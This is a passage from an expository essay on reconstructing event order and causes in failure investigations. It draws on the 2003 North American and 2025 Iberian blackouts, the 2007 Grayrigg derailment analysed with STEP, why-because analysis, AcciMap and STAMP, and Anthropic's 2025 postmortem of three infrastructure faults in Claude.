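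| 15:39 to 16:08 | Sixteen lower-voltage lines fail |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central line trips |
| 16:10:38.6 | Northern Ohio loses its last major line to the east; power surges around Lake Erie to reach it |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over; more than 508 generating units have shut down |

The three large lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:42 had all touched overgrown trees, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The Sammis–Star line failed without touching anything. Its relay was a device that disconnected the line when it detected the low voltage and high current that a short circuit produces. By 16:05:57 the line was so overloaded, and its voltage so low, that the relay reacted as if there were a short circuit. In the next five minutes, relays of the same type, or set to work the same way, disconnected another thirteen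 important lines.

The alarm software failed between 14:14, when the last valid alarm arrived, and 14:27:16, when a line tripped and reconnected without setting off an alarm. This was at least 38 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line was lost, so a clock error of a few minutes could not reverse the order of the two events.

It is harder to establish when people learned of the failures. One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry on the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the task force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. FirstEnergy told investigators that it had discovered the Harding–Chamberlin failure while following up a call from MISO at 15:36. The investigators found nothing in the control-room logs or telephone transcripts to show that anyone there knew of it until after the blackout.

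### Clocks that disagreed

Much of the data carried timestamps, but companies made them in different ways and not all of their clocks followed the national time standard. For example, when MISO phoned FirstEnergy at 15:36 about an overloaded line, MISO's recording of the call was timestamped 14:43. Anyone who trusted that time would have concluded that MISO raised the overload 22 minutes before the first of the three large lines failed, and that FirstEnergy had ignored an early warning.

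MISO's clock was 53 minutes behind, perhaps because it was set to standard time and ran seven minutes fast. Another MISO call, twelve minutes later, needed the same correction. A constant error like this is easy to correct once someone notices it. Recordings of the same call from both ends can also link two clocks, much as a message between computers does under Lamport's happens-before relation.

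Even with correct clocks, the order of some events would have been uncertain, because grid control systems collected readings at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. One system in Michigan recorded power flows every two seconds, and so missed the fast swings that began at 16:10:36. The clock error e in the rule for comparing timestamps must also allow for the interval between readings, since a change may have occurred at any point since the previous one.

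### Correcting the clocks with power flows

The investigators could correct many of the recorded times because a failure in one part of a grid has measurable effects elsewhere. When a line trips, the power it carried shifts almost at once to other routes, and recorders there register a jump. Suppose a utility logged a trip at 16:09:20, but a recorder with a reliable clock shows the matching jump at 16:09:06. The utility's clock was probably 14 seconds fast, and the investigators can subtract 14 seconds from the log's other entries if the error was steady.

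The task force linked individual trips to power flows, voltages and frequencies that Hydro One, an Ontario grid company, and others had recorded. It then checked the sequence with a computer model of the grid. The model started from conditions at 16:05:50 and calculated what followed, eventually in steps of 1/240 of a second. The modellers compared its flows and voltages with the recordings at each moment. If the two differed too much, they considered whether a company had recorded an event at the wrong time, or whether an event that had seemed unimportant had mattered. They corrected the official sequence several times.

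One pair of times in the final report still appears to be in the wrong order. The task force wrote that the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped at 16:09:06.3 and that this caused power to surge from New York through Ontario into Michigan. But it also wrote that flows on New York's borders began to jump at 16:09:05, which would put the surge 1.3 seconds before its cause.

Under the clock rule, those stamps prove that the surge came first only if e is below 0.65 seconds. The task force gave no figure for e, and "16:09:05" may have had its fraction of a second dropped, so the stamps don't establish the order. The physics is stronger evidence, because the lost line had been the main route for power into Cleveland and Toledo from the south and west, and without it the power had to go around Lake Erie.

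This method risks circular reasoning. The people in Bechlivanidis and Lagnado's experiments rearranged events to fit their beliefs about causes, and an engineer who moves a timestamp until a simulation fits is deliberately doing something similar. The engineer has much better reason to trust the result, because the laws of electric circuits are not in doubt and each time has to agree with many recordings at once. A false time that improved the match in Ohio would probably worsen it in Ontario.

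But a mismatch can also come from the model. The task force found that models in use before the blackout had often underestimated customers' demand for reactive power, the part of the supply that keeps voltage up. Once investigators have corrected a time to agree with the model, they can't use the corrected order as independent support for what the model implies about causes.

### Simulation as a test of cause

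The task force published a first timeline on 12 September 2003, four weeks after the blackout. It was not meant to explain how the events had caused one another or to assign fault. The investigators tested causes by rerunning the model with one condition changed.

Two early failures show why the simulations were worth running. Eastlake 5 tripped at 13:31, and the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio tripped at 14:02 after touching a tree. Both came before the line failures around Cleveland, so a reader with only a timeline might give them equal weight. In the simulations, once Harding–Chamberlin was out of service, some further single failures would have overloaded other lines beyond their emergency limits, but not if Eastlake 5 had been running. The state of Stuart–Atlanta made no difference to FirstEnergy's lines. Its failure contributed because MISO's software still counted the line as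 working and could not produce a valid picture of the grid until someone corrected this.

The investigators also concluded that the lines in Ohio failed before voltages became low. The first lines tripped because of trees, while voltages were still workable, and the voltage steadied after each loss. The investigators therefore rejected some people's description of the blackout as a voltage collapse, in which low voltage makes equipment trip and each trip lowers the voltage further.

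The most important simulations concerned load-shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to relieve the grid. The investigators tested cuts around Cleveland and Akron at two points in the afternoon:

| Point in time | Power cut | Voltage at Star substation (% of normal) | Load on the line at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | None | 91.7% | Star–South Canton, 91% of emergency rating |
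| | 500 MW | 95.6% | 87% |
| | 1,000 MW | 96.6% | 81% |
| Before 16:05:57 | None | 90.8% | Sammis–Star, 120% of rating |
| | 1,500 MW | 95.9% | 101% |

The early cuts might not have kept Star–South Canton in service, since it had already touched a tree and was about to touch it again, but according to the model they would have kept Sammis–Star from tripping later. By 16:05, preventing that trip would have required a cut of 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand at 3 p.m. The task force concluded that such a cut could have averted the blackout.

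That conclusion seems sound, even though the cut would have left Sammis–Star slightly above its rating. A low ratio of voltage to current tripped the line, and based on the figures in the table, a cut of 1,500 MW would have raised that ratio by about a quarter.

The task force was less consistent about when it became too late to avert the cascade by shedding load. In one passage it wrote that the chance ended when Sammis–Star tripped. In another, it wrote that an automatic system might have acted as late as 16:09:06 and still cut enough load to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the cascade. Both statements can be true if the first refers to what people could have done with the equipment they had. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding and few of the remotely controlled switches that let a control room cut off customers quickly.

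A model of the grid also can't show whether the operators would have ordered the cut if their alarms had worked. The investigators had to rely on the telephone tapes for that, which hindsight could not have affected. When AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 15:19 to confirm that a shared line had tripped, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had had no alarms and so saw no problem. This strongly suggests that the silent alarms helped to keep the operators from acting. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, and no one cut any load in the 20 minutes that remained.

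The model could only partly show what would have happened if the relays that spread the cascade had not tripped the overloaded lines. The lines would have stayed in service until they sagged into something. One line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal load. The investigators thought that between 15 minutes and an hour of extra time might have let operators recognise the problem and act. But the delay depended on the wind and on each line's tension and height above the ground, which no model could capture well enough. They concluded that the relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

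### What remained uncertain in 2003

By the time the final report appeared, the model closely matched the recordings up to 16:10:40. The cascade continued for at least another minute, for which the task force offered only its "best hypotheses". It warned that the events were so complex that no one may ever fully prove what happened. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report published in July 2004 by NERC, the North American grid-reliability council, expanded on the task force's work.

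Generator trips were particularly hard to put in order. Many owners gave little information about why their units had tripped, and it was often unclear whether the reported time marked when a unit detected a problem or when it stopped supplying power, several seconds later. Near Cleveland, the Lakeshore unit tripped at 16:10:40 and the Perry nuclear plant at 16:10:41.7. If one of those times marks detection and the other disconnection, the 1.7-second gap is weak evidence of which plant got into trouble first.

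The task force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every kind of facility whose data a future investigation might need. It also asked the industry to decide where the grid needed high-speed recorders, install them by the end of 2004, agree on common rules for recording, and keep the data for a minimum period. An existing standard required recorders, but many of them did not follow a common clock. The cost of synchronising them was modest, and the investigators wrote that doing so would have made their work much faster and easier.

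GPS timing would have removed most of the clock error, but common recording rules matter as much as the clocks because investigators also need to know what event a generator's trip time marks.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of experts two weeks later and describes the panel's work in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel's factual report of October 2025 gave a detailed order of events, and its final report of March 2026 analysed the causes.

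In Ohio, voltage had fallen as lines failed, but in Spain it rose quickly while generators disconnected one after another. The panel had never before seen this combination in a blackout on the continental European grid. It attributed the 2025 blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that reduced their output rapidly or disconnected.

Digital Substation, a trade site, puts the first generator trips at 12:32 and the length of the cascade at about 90 seconds. The stamps for the first trips and the total blackout differ by 60 seconds, so under the clock rule they establish an order only if e is below 30 seconds. Rounding to the nearest minute can alone introduce an error that large. The order is certain anyway, because generators can't disconnect from a grid that is already dead. But the stamps can't show which of two power plants disconnected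 first during the cascade.

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), the panel collected data from generating units, large grid users, and the operators of transmission and local distribution networks. It also requested data in writing from the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid. The factual report came out more than five months after the blackout. The first timeline of the 2003 blackout came out after four weeks, but it was far shorter.

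Grid operators had incomplete information about small solar installations. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, the panel learned from equipment manufacturers that many small solar units had shut down because of high voltage. These units can shut down even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is within its limits. An investigator with only the transmission records could see that demand on the grid rose, but not that it rose because homes had lost their own solar power.

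The main findings appear to have been stable. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, wrote that the final report confirmed what the panel had concluded in October. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same panel produced both. Two experts from grid operators outside the affected area led the panel, but Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart were also members, so companies under examination helped to write the account. The panel needed inside knowledge of the two grids, and FirstEnergy had supplied the same kind of knowledge in 2003, when the investigators built their simulations on its data and model.

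### The dispute over responsibility

Public debate in Spain is mostly about what caused the blackout and who is responsible, rather than the order of events. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of Aelec, an association of large electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large machines that turn in step with the grid and help to steady it). She also said that Red Eléctrica had failed to correct a weakness in voltage control despite several earlier warnings. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report appeared.

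Even a perfect record of the 90 seconds could not settle this. The factual report's sequence starts at 9:00 that morning, according to the preamble quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, while the warnings that Aelec cites came earlier. One side could also ask whether the grid would have survived with more synchronous generators running and everything else unchanged, while the other asks whether it would have survived with the same generators if they had controlled voltage better or stayed connected longer. The answer to both questions may be yes, and each side can cite something from the panel's list of interacting factors.

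Maturana and Blackburn report that the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, and that the government and some experts rejected claims that this dependence had exposed the grid to a blackout. Fresco (2026), in *Un año después del apagón, sí sabemos sus causas*, insisted that renewables were never the cause. He runs a renewable-energy association and has an interest in that conclusion, as Aelec does in its own. The panel's findings partly support his view because they concern how the grid controlled voltage. But they also include the disconnection of generators and the sensitivity of small solar units, so it would go too far to say that renewable plants played no part in the sequence.

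More recent criticism concerns the recovery from the blackout. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator wants Red Eléctrica to have more control over the power stations that restart the grid, and that no one has ever fully tested the restart process. These failings may help explain how long the blackout lasted, but not why it began, because they only had an effect afterwards.

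Under the 2003 investigators' explicit rule, a missed chance to prevent a failure counted as a "root cause" only if someone was able to take the preventive action and had a responsibility to take it. A simulation can help determine whether someone was able to act, but responsibility depends on laws, contracts and grid rules. In Spain, the question of responsibility has now reached the courts. *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (Irigoyen, 2026) reports that Repsol is suing three electricity companies over its losses and also holds Red Eléctrica responsible.

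## One train derailment analysed by several methods

The investigators of both blackouts could start from timestamps, but after a mechanical failure investigators often have to infer the order from the broken parts, because bolts and steel bars don't record when they fail. They must also choose among several rival methods that safety researchers have devised for setting out findings. A derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England, is useful for comparing these methods because two researchers later reanalysed the official findings with three of them.

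At 20:12 on 23 February 2007, an express train from London to Glasgow derailed near Grayrigg at 95 mph. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. The main account is *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the UK's independent investigator of railway accidents.

### How the points came apart

The train derailed at a set of points, where movable rails can divert a train to another track. The two movable rails, called switch rails, lie between two fixed rails, called stock rails. For a train staying on its own line at Grayrigg, the right-hand switch rail lay almost against its stock rail, while the left-hand switch rail had to stand clear of its stock rail to leave a gap for the wheels. Three steel stretcher bars and a lock stretcher bar tied the switch rails together and kept that gap open.

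RAIB concluded that the parts failed in this order:

1. The nuts joining the third bar to the right-hand switch rail unwound, and the joint came apart.
2. The third bar broke.
3. The second bar's joints with both rails failed, and the bar came away.
4. The lock bar and the first bar lost their hold on the left-hand switch rail.

The left-hand switch rail was then free to move towards its stock rail. The train's left-hand wheels passed on the wrong side of that switch rail, ran into the narrowing space between the two switch rails and climbed over them.

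Each failure made the next more likely, because it let the left-hand switch rail move further into the path of the wheels. RAIB estimated that the backs of the wheels overlapped the rail by up to 10 mm after the first failure, 16 to 28 mm after the second and 34 to 46 mm after the third. The points had been set up incorrectly, with a gap of about 8 mm between the right-hand switch rail and its stock rail instead of 1.5 mm. With the correct gap, the left-hand switch rail would have stayed clear of the wheels even after the first joint failed, and this contact would not have begun.

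### Reading the order from the broken parts

The third bar's fracture surface had no rust, so the break was recent. The surface also showed that a fatigue crack had grown quickly, which takes large, repeated loads. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, measured the forces on similar points at RAIB's request. The forces reached about 4 kilonewtons (kN) in normal use and up to 20 kN when wheels struck the switch rail. A computer model predicted that the larger loads would shorten a bar's life from tens of years to weeks, and that the stress would be greatest where this bar had broken. The wheels could strike the rail only after the joint had come apart, so RAIB concluded that the joint had failed first.

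In this argument the time order follows from a causal claim, which reverses the usual procedure. It is convincing because RAIB tested the causal claim separately, on other points and in a model. However, a patroller had already found the same joint undone on 7 January, and a repair team had fitted new nuts and bolts that day. The bar may have started to crack before the repair, and RAIB could not tell how much of the crack predated it.

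RAIB also had some dated evidence. Network Rail's measurement trains had passed over the points three times in the last weeks:

| Date | Recorded by the train | Condition of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Gap for the wheels about 60 mm | Third bar unbroken |
| 12 February, 22:17 | Gap below 40 mm | Third bar broken |
| 21 February | Gap 20 to 25 mm; second bar missing from photographs | Second bar gone |

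The third bar therefore broke at some point during a 33-day period, and the second came away in the nine days after that. These timings are far less precise than a computer log's, but the order is secure because the two periods don't overlap. The photographs of 21 February look like an obvious warning only in hindsight, because none of the trains' systems was designed to flag this kind of defect. RAIB found the evidence only through a special analysis of the data after the accident.

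RAIB could not determine whether the lock bar's joint or the first bar's bracket failed last. The summary of its report dates both failures to the final two days before the derailment, while the detailed analysis places them only between 12 and 23 February. The 2008 edition contains other errors. It dates the earliest evidence of the wide gap to April 2006 in one place and April 2004 in another, and it once puts the missed inspection in 2008, a year after the crash.

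RAIB found no evidence that earlier work to realign the track through the points had put abnormal loads on them. The work looked suspicious mainly because a crew did it on the night of 2 December 2006, five weeks before the patroller found the joint undone. RAIB compared recordings made before and after the work and found little change, except that the ride was slightly smoother afterwards.

The cause of the joint's failure is less certain than its timing. RAIB calculated that each of the joint's two bolts had to provide a clamping force of at least 31 kN to resist normal traffic. A bolt tightened exactly as specified could provide between 26 and 93 kN, depending on friction in the thread, so correct tightening might not have been enough. But the joint had held since 2001 without any recorded failure, and RAIB could not establish whether the loads or the maintenance had changed.

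### The inspection that stopped short

Patrollers were supposed to walk this stretch every week and look for loose or broken parts. Access restrictions meant they could do so only on Sundays, between first light and about ten in the morning. At a meeting on Monday 12 February, the local track section manager agreed to combine the next patrol with his own inspection, which covered a shorter stretch. By Sunday he had forgotten this agreement, so he turned back before reaching the points and left 1,520 yards unexamined. At the next day's meeting, staff recorded the patrol as complete.

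The third bar had broken by then, so the missed inspection cannot have contributed to the first two failures. It could only have allowed the damage to continue. RAIB nevertheless listed it, along with the failed joint and the wide gap, as one of three factors that were all necessary for the accident.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two. RAIB could examine the joint and the gap physically, but it had to judge whether a patroller would have noticed the damage. It thought the third bar's condition should have been visible, but patrollers' averages ranged from one to 19 recorded defects per inspection. Workers who came that morning to clamp a flawed rail about 22 metres away noticed nothing wrong with the points, although they had not come to inspect them. An inspection would probably have prevented the derailment, but this is too uncertain to call the lack of one "necessary".

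No one at the meeting noticed the omission, and RAIB called this failure "contributory", meaning that correcting it would not have prevented the accident. That is hard to defend, because Network Rail's rules required a supervisor who learned of a missed patrol to arrange another as soon as possible, and four days remained before the crash. Restricted access might have delayed the new patrol, but witnesses indicated that staff normally dealt with such omissions in time.

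The maintenance records were poor evidence of what work had been done. The team responsible for three-monthly maintenance photocopied old forms, covered the signatures with correction fluid and signed them again. Its form for September 2006 was an exact copy of June's apart from the signatures. Investigators could not tell from these forms whether anyone had checked a particular bolt.

### STEP puts every actor on a timeline

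In 1987 the accident investigators Kingsley Hendrick and Ludwig Benner published a method called Sequentially Timed Events Plotting, or STEP. It uses a chart with a row for each actor and time running from left to right. An actor can be a person or an object, provided that it did something that affected the outcome. An investigator builds the chart in four steps:

1. Write each event as one actor doing one thing, and note its time and the source of the information.
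2. Place the event in that actor's row at the right time.
3. Draw arrows from each event to the later events it helped to produce.
4. Read along each row for gaps, compare rows for events in the wrong order, and check whether the events at the start of the arrows were enough to produce the event at the end.

A small chart for Grayrigg might look like this, with the arrows left out:

| Actor | 7 January | By the end of 12 February | 18 February | By 21 February | 23 February |
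|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair team | Fits new nuts and bolts | | | | |
| Nuts on third bar | | Unwind | | | |
| Trains | | Begin to hit left-hand switch rail | | | One derails |
| Third bar | | Breaks | | | |
| Track section manager | | Agrees to patrol as far as the points | Turns back before reaching them | | |
| Second bar | | | | Comes away | |

One arrow runs from the nuts unwinding to the trains hitting the rail, and another from there to the third bar breaking. All three events fall in the same column, so the dates alone can't put them in order, and the investigator has to rely on the fracture evidence.

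The manager's row shows how the checks work. An investigator reading along it would ask what happened between 12 and 18 February. RAIB reports that he attended a training course and dealt with an urgent track fault, which may help explain why he forgot. Under the last check, the investigator can't draw just one arrow to the derailment, from the manager's turning back, because turning back can't derail a train by itself. Arrows from the damaged parts must also lead to the derailment.

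The wide gap is harder to place because RAIB did not identify who had set it or when, although photographs show that it existed by April 2004. An investigator could add a row for an unknown fitter, with a question mark, to at least show what is missing. STEP is less suited to conditions that no one created at a particular moment, such as Network Rail's belief that this design of points carried little risk.

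### Why-because analysis tests every link

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed why-because analysis in the 1990s. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, asking why each event happened. Every proposed cause has to pass the counterfactual test, meaning that the event would not have happened without it. The analyst then checks whether the listed causes together would have been enough to produce the event. If not, at least one is missing. The result is a graph whose arrows connect causes to effects and never form a loop.

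Part of the Grayrigg graph, put into words, would be:

- The train derailed because it ran over the points after the left-hand switch rail had moved close to its stock rail.
- The switch rail had moved because all four bars had failed and no one had repaired them.
- The third bar had broken because passing wheels were hitting the switch rail.
- The wheels were hitting it because the third bar's joint had come apart and the gap on the right was too wide.
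- No one had repaired the bars because no one had noticed the damage, and the inspection of 18 February had stopped short of the points.

The failed joint and the incorrect gap both pass the counterfactual test as causes of the wheels hitting the rail. If the joint had held, the bar would have kept the switch rail clear, and if the gap had been correct, the rail would have stopped short of the wheels. Two arrows therefore lead to the same event, although the gap was already incorrect at least two years before the joint failed.

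The counterfactual test also removes events that belong on a timeline but did not help cause the accident. The third bar broke in a second place when its loose short end struck the longer section. This happened before the derailment, but RAIB found that it did not contribute to the collapse of the points. The second break would appear on a complete STEP chart but not in the why-because graph.

The line about the inspection is the most problematic. A patroller walked past the points on 11 February and reported no defects, 37 hours before a measurement train recorded the effects of the broken bar. RAIB could not establish whether there had been any damage for him to see. An accurate graph would therefore mark the explanation of why no one noticed as uncertain.

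Checks elsewhere on the network partly support the claim that the accident needed a combination of factors. Network Rail found loose fasteners and wide gaps at many other points. According to RAIB's online summary, *Report 20/2008* (2008), Network Rail found no other points in a similar state with all three factors present. This suggests that a loose joint or a wide gap does not usually cause a derailment by itself, but it doesn't prove that each of the three factors was necessary at Grayrigg.

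### AcciMap and STAMP look further up

Analysts can extend both kinds of diagram to managers and regulators, but neither method requires it. AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, does require it. It arranges the causes of an accident on six levels, from top to bottom: government, regulators, company management, technical and operational management, physical events and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings. Arrows show influence, usually from higher levels to lower ones.

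At Grayrigg, an analyst might start with the decisions that restricted access to the track. An arrow leads from these to the short time available for inspections, and another to the manager's decision to combine two inspections. Further arrows lead from there to the missed inspection, and then to the failure of the points. Unlike the counterfactual test, such an arrow requires only that one thing influenced another. RAIB called the restricted access a contributory factor, so the accident might have happened without it.

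STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events. An analyst first states the safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for the system to stay safe. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back, and examines why the controls failed, including whether the people in charge misunderstood what they were controlling.

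One constraint at Grayrigg was that maintenance had to correct any defects in the points. The weekly patrol was a control meant to enforce this, and it failed on 18 February. The feedback failed the next day, when staff recorded the patrol as complete. On 20 February the engineer above the track section manager signed off the manager's inspection report and could not have known that no one had looked at the points. This signature is important in STAMP because it shows that the organisation had lost track of the condition of its equipment, though it hardly matters in a chain of events because it damaged nothing.

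### Two researchers and three methods

In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) applied AcciMap, STAMP and a model from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) to the Grayrigg derailment. The ATSB model is a version of the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up like holes in slices of cheese. Underwood and Waterson wanted to know whether this older model could still compete with the newer methods.

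All three analyses covered everything from the track to the regulator, but they emphasised different things:

- The ATSB chart contained few individual actions and many local conditions and inadequate safeguards, with Network Rail's approach to maintenance behind many of them.
- The AcciMap gave prominence to the reuse of old nuts and bolts and to the faults that no one detected.
- The STAMP analysis drew attention to failures of communication and control, such as the lack of training about the gap and the inability of the signalling system to detect that the points had failed.

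STAMP took about twice as long to apply as either of the other methods, and its results did not fit into a single diagram. Underwood and Waterson concluded that STAMP expressed the theory of complex systems most clearly, but that the ATSB model suited working investigators.

The study cannot show how much of the difference came from the methods. Underwood carried out the ATSB and STAMP analyses and Waterson the AcciMap, so the AcciMap differed from the other two in analyst as well as method. They then reviewed each other's work and discussed disagreements until they agreed, which would have hidden some of the differences. They rated the reliability of the ATSB model and STAMP as moderate and that of AcciMap as low, but these ratings were their own judgements, based largely on how much guidance each method offers.

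None of the methods could supply evidence that RAIB had not published. The government level at the top of the AcciMap stayed empty, and the STAMP analysis could not show whether years of reorganisation had gradually made the railway less safe. These gaps are useful because they show what an investigator might have looked for.

A diagram can also make a claim look firmer than the evidence behind it. The AcciMap shows the reuse of nuts and bolts as a direct contributor to the joint's weakness, but RAIB, at least in its 2008 edition, had left open whether the replacements fitted on 7 January were new or second-hand. The STAMP timeline lists five patrols that "reported no defects", but RAIB noted that patrollers there did not usually make a record when they found nothing. Those entries are therefore based on an absence of records, and RAIB could not verify the state of the points on those dates.

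Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual was based on what they called a complex linear model of accidents, in which several lines of cause and effect combine. They argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that organisations then typically fix those causes. The argument is plausible, and the different emphases at Grayrigg fit it. But a study of manuals can't measure how much investigators' findings would change if they used a different manual.

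### Where a chain begins

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. She argues that the choice of first event is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier one. She also argues that chains encourage linear thinking, which leads people to overlook feedback, where an effect influences its own cause.

Grayrigg supports her point about the first event. RAIB called the joint's failure after 7 January 2007 the "first failure", but the same joint had already failed before that date. The wide gap dated from 2004 or earlier. Members of the maintenance team were due to learn how to set it on a training course, but the course did not go ahead in 2005 or 2006. The design of the points was more than 35 years old. The accident looks like one man's lapse of memory if the chain starts with the manager's walk on 18 February, but like an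 engineering failure if it starts with the design.

The usual reply is that a causal explanation need not be a single chain. Barnatt and Jack (2018), in *Safety analysis in a modern railway setting*, note that James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, contested such criticism with two colleagues in 2006. Underwood and Waterson report that Reason's group described accidents as several factors from different levels of a system coming together. The group added that it had never intended the model to imply that causes follow one another in time. A why-because graph is an even more direct answer to the objection, since several arrows can lead to and from the same event.

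A graph can also represent feedback without a loop if each round is drawn as separate events. The wheels hit the rail, a bar failed, the wheels hit the rail harder, and another bar failed. An analyst can draw these as four events in sequence. This works well for the points, where RAIB could estimate the contact at each stage.

A causal graph works less well for organisations. Network Rail thought the risk from these points was low, and RAIB found that this belief had weakened the inspection and reporting of faults. Poor reporting would in turn have made the risk look low. An analyst could show the belief and the level of reporting separately for each year, but no one has the evidence to fill in such a graph. A diagram of the control structure shows this loop more simply, though it leaves out the detailed order of events.

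The reply does not settle where to begin, because an investigator tracing back along each branch of the graph still has to stop somewhere. The best an investigator can do is state the rule for stopping. At Grayrigg, a sensible rule for the physical failures would be to trace each part back to the last time someone knew it was sound. For the third bar's joint, this is the repair on 7 January, if the repair was adequate. The bar itself may already have been cracked by then, so its starting point must be earlier. RAIB could therefore defend its choice of first failure as a starting point for the joint, but not as the beginning of everything that went wrong.

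### How often analysts agree

If a method is reliable, different people who use it on the same accident should produce similar results. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The two that used STAMP shared 61% of their contributing factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 31%. In the later journal version, Jun, Waterson and Filho (2018) gave these figures as 65% and 38%, and found an overlap as low as 8% between analyses that used different methods.

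Each method had only two analyses, so one careful or eccentric analyst could have changed these percentages a lot. The change between the two versions also suggests that the result depends on how the researchers decide whether two differently worded factors are the same.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test using the Uber crash in Tempe. Thirty safety professionals learned AcciMap, STAMP and a newer method, AcciNet, at a one-day workshop. They applied all three to the crash, and again four weeks later. The researchers measured how well each person's two attempts matched and how well ten of the participants agreed with one another.

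All three methods produced only weak to moderate correlations. Agreement between people was significantly higher with STAMP than with the other two, but the methods did not differ significantly in how consistent people were with themselves. These results probably overstate how much people would agree in a real investigation, because the researchers supplied the contributing factors and participants only had to classify and connect them. The materials may partly explain STAMP's advantage, since its list had 17 factors against AcciMap's 37 and its form already named the people and organisations involved.

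The links between factors, which matter most for causal order, can vary even more. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an experiment by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) in which three teams used AcciMap on the same healthcare case. One team drew 15 causal links, another 21 and the third 31. The teams agreed more about physical events and the people directly involved than about the organisation above them. Similarly, at Grayrigg, physical tests support the order of the first failures, but findings about management's influence rest mostly on judgement.

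### Agreement is not accuracy

Analysts can agree and all be wrong. If several of them had worked only from the depot's inspection schedule, they would all have wrongly concluded that someone had inspected the points on 18 February, because the schedule recorded the patrol as complete. A more reliable method would have made them reach this wrong conclusion more consistently. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is mistaken, either. One team may draw 31 links where another draws 15 because it divided the same sequence into smaller steps.

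Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tried to measure accuracy by comparing participants' analyses with one by experts. The results for AcciMap, STAMP and AcciNet were all moderate, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the participants agreed with the experts, who could have been wrong about the accident.

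Better evidence comes from tests whose results don't depend on the analysts' opinions. Such tests could have refuted RAIB's claim that the joint failed before the third bar if the measured forces had been too small to break the bar in a few weeks, or if the model had placed the greatest stress somewhere else. No comparable test exists for the claim that restricted access led the manager to combine his inspections. Several analysts might identify that causal link independently, but they would all be relying on the same witnesses and report.

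## Three overlapping faults in Claude in 2025

Unlike the investigators at Grayrigg, engineers who run an online service can undo a change and see whether the trouble stops. But they first have to find the right change, which is difficult when several faults are active at once and users describe all of them as worse answers. This happened in August and September 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

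Anthropic's main account is McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in the table below are Claude models of different sizes.

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix began on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
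| Top-k fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

### How each fault worked

The routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers, which happened to send many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. Both contributed to the peak, because the change would have been harmless without the routing error, and the share of misrouted requests would probably have stayed near 0.8% if engineers hadn't made the change. However, the load-balancing change can't explain any complaint from before 29 August.

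Routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to their tests of new releases.

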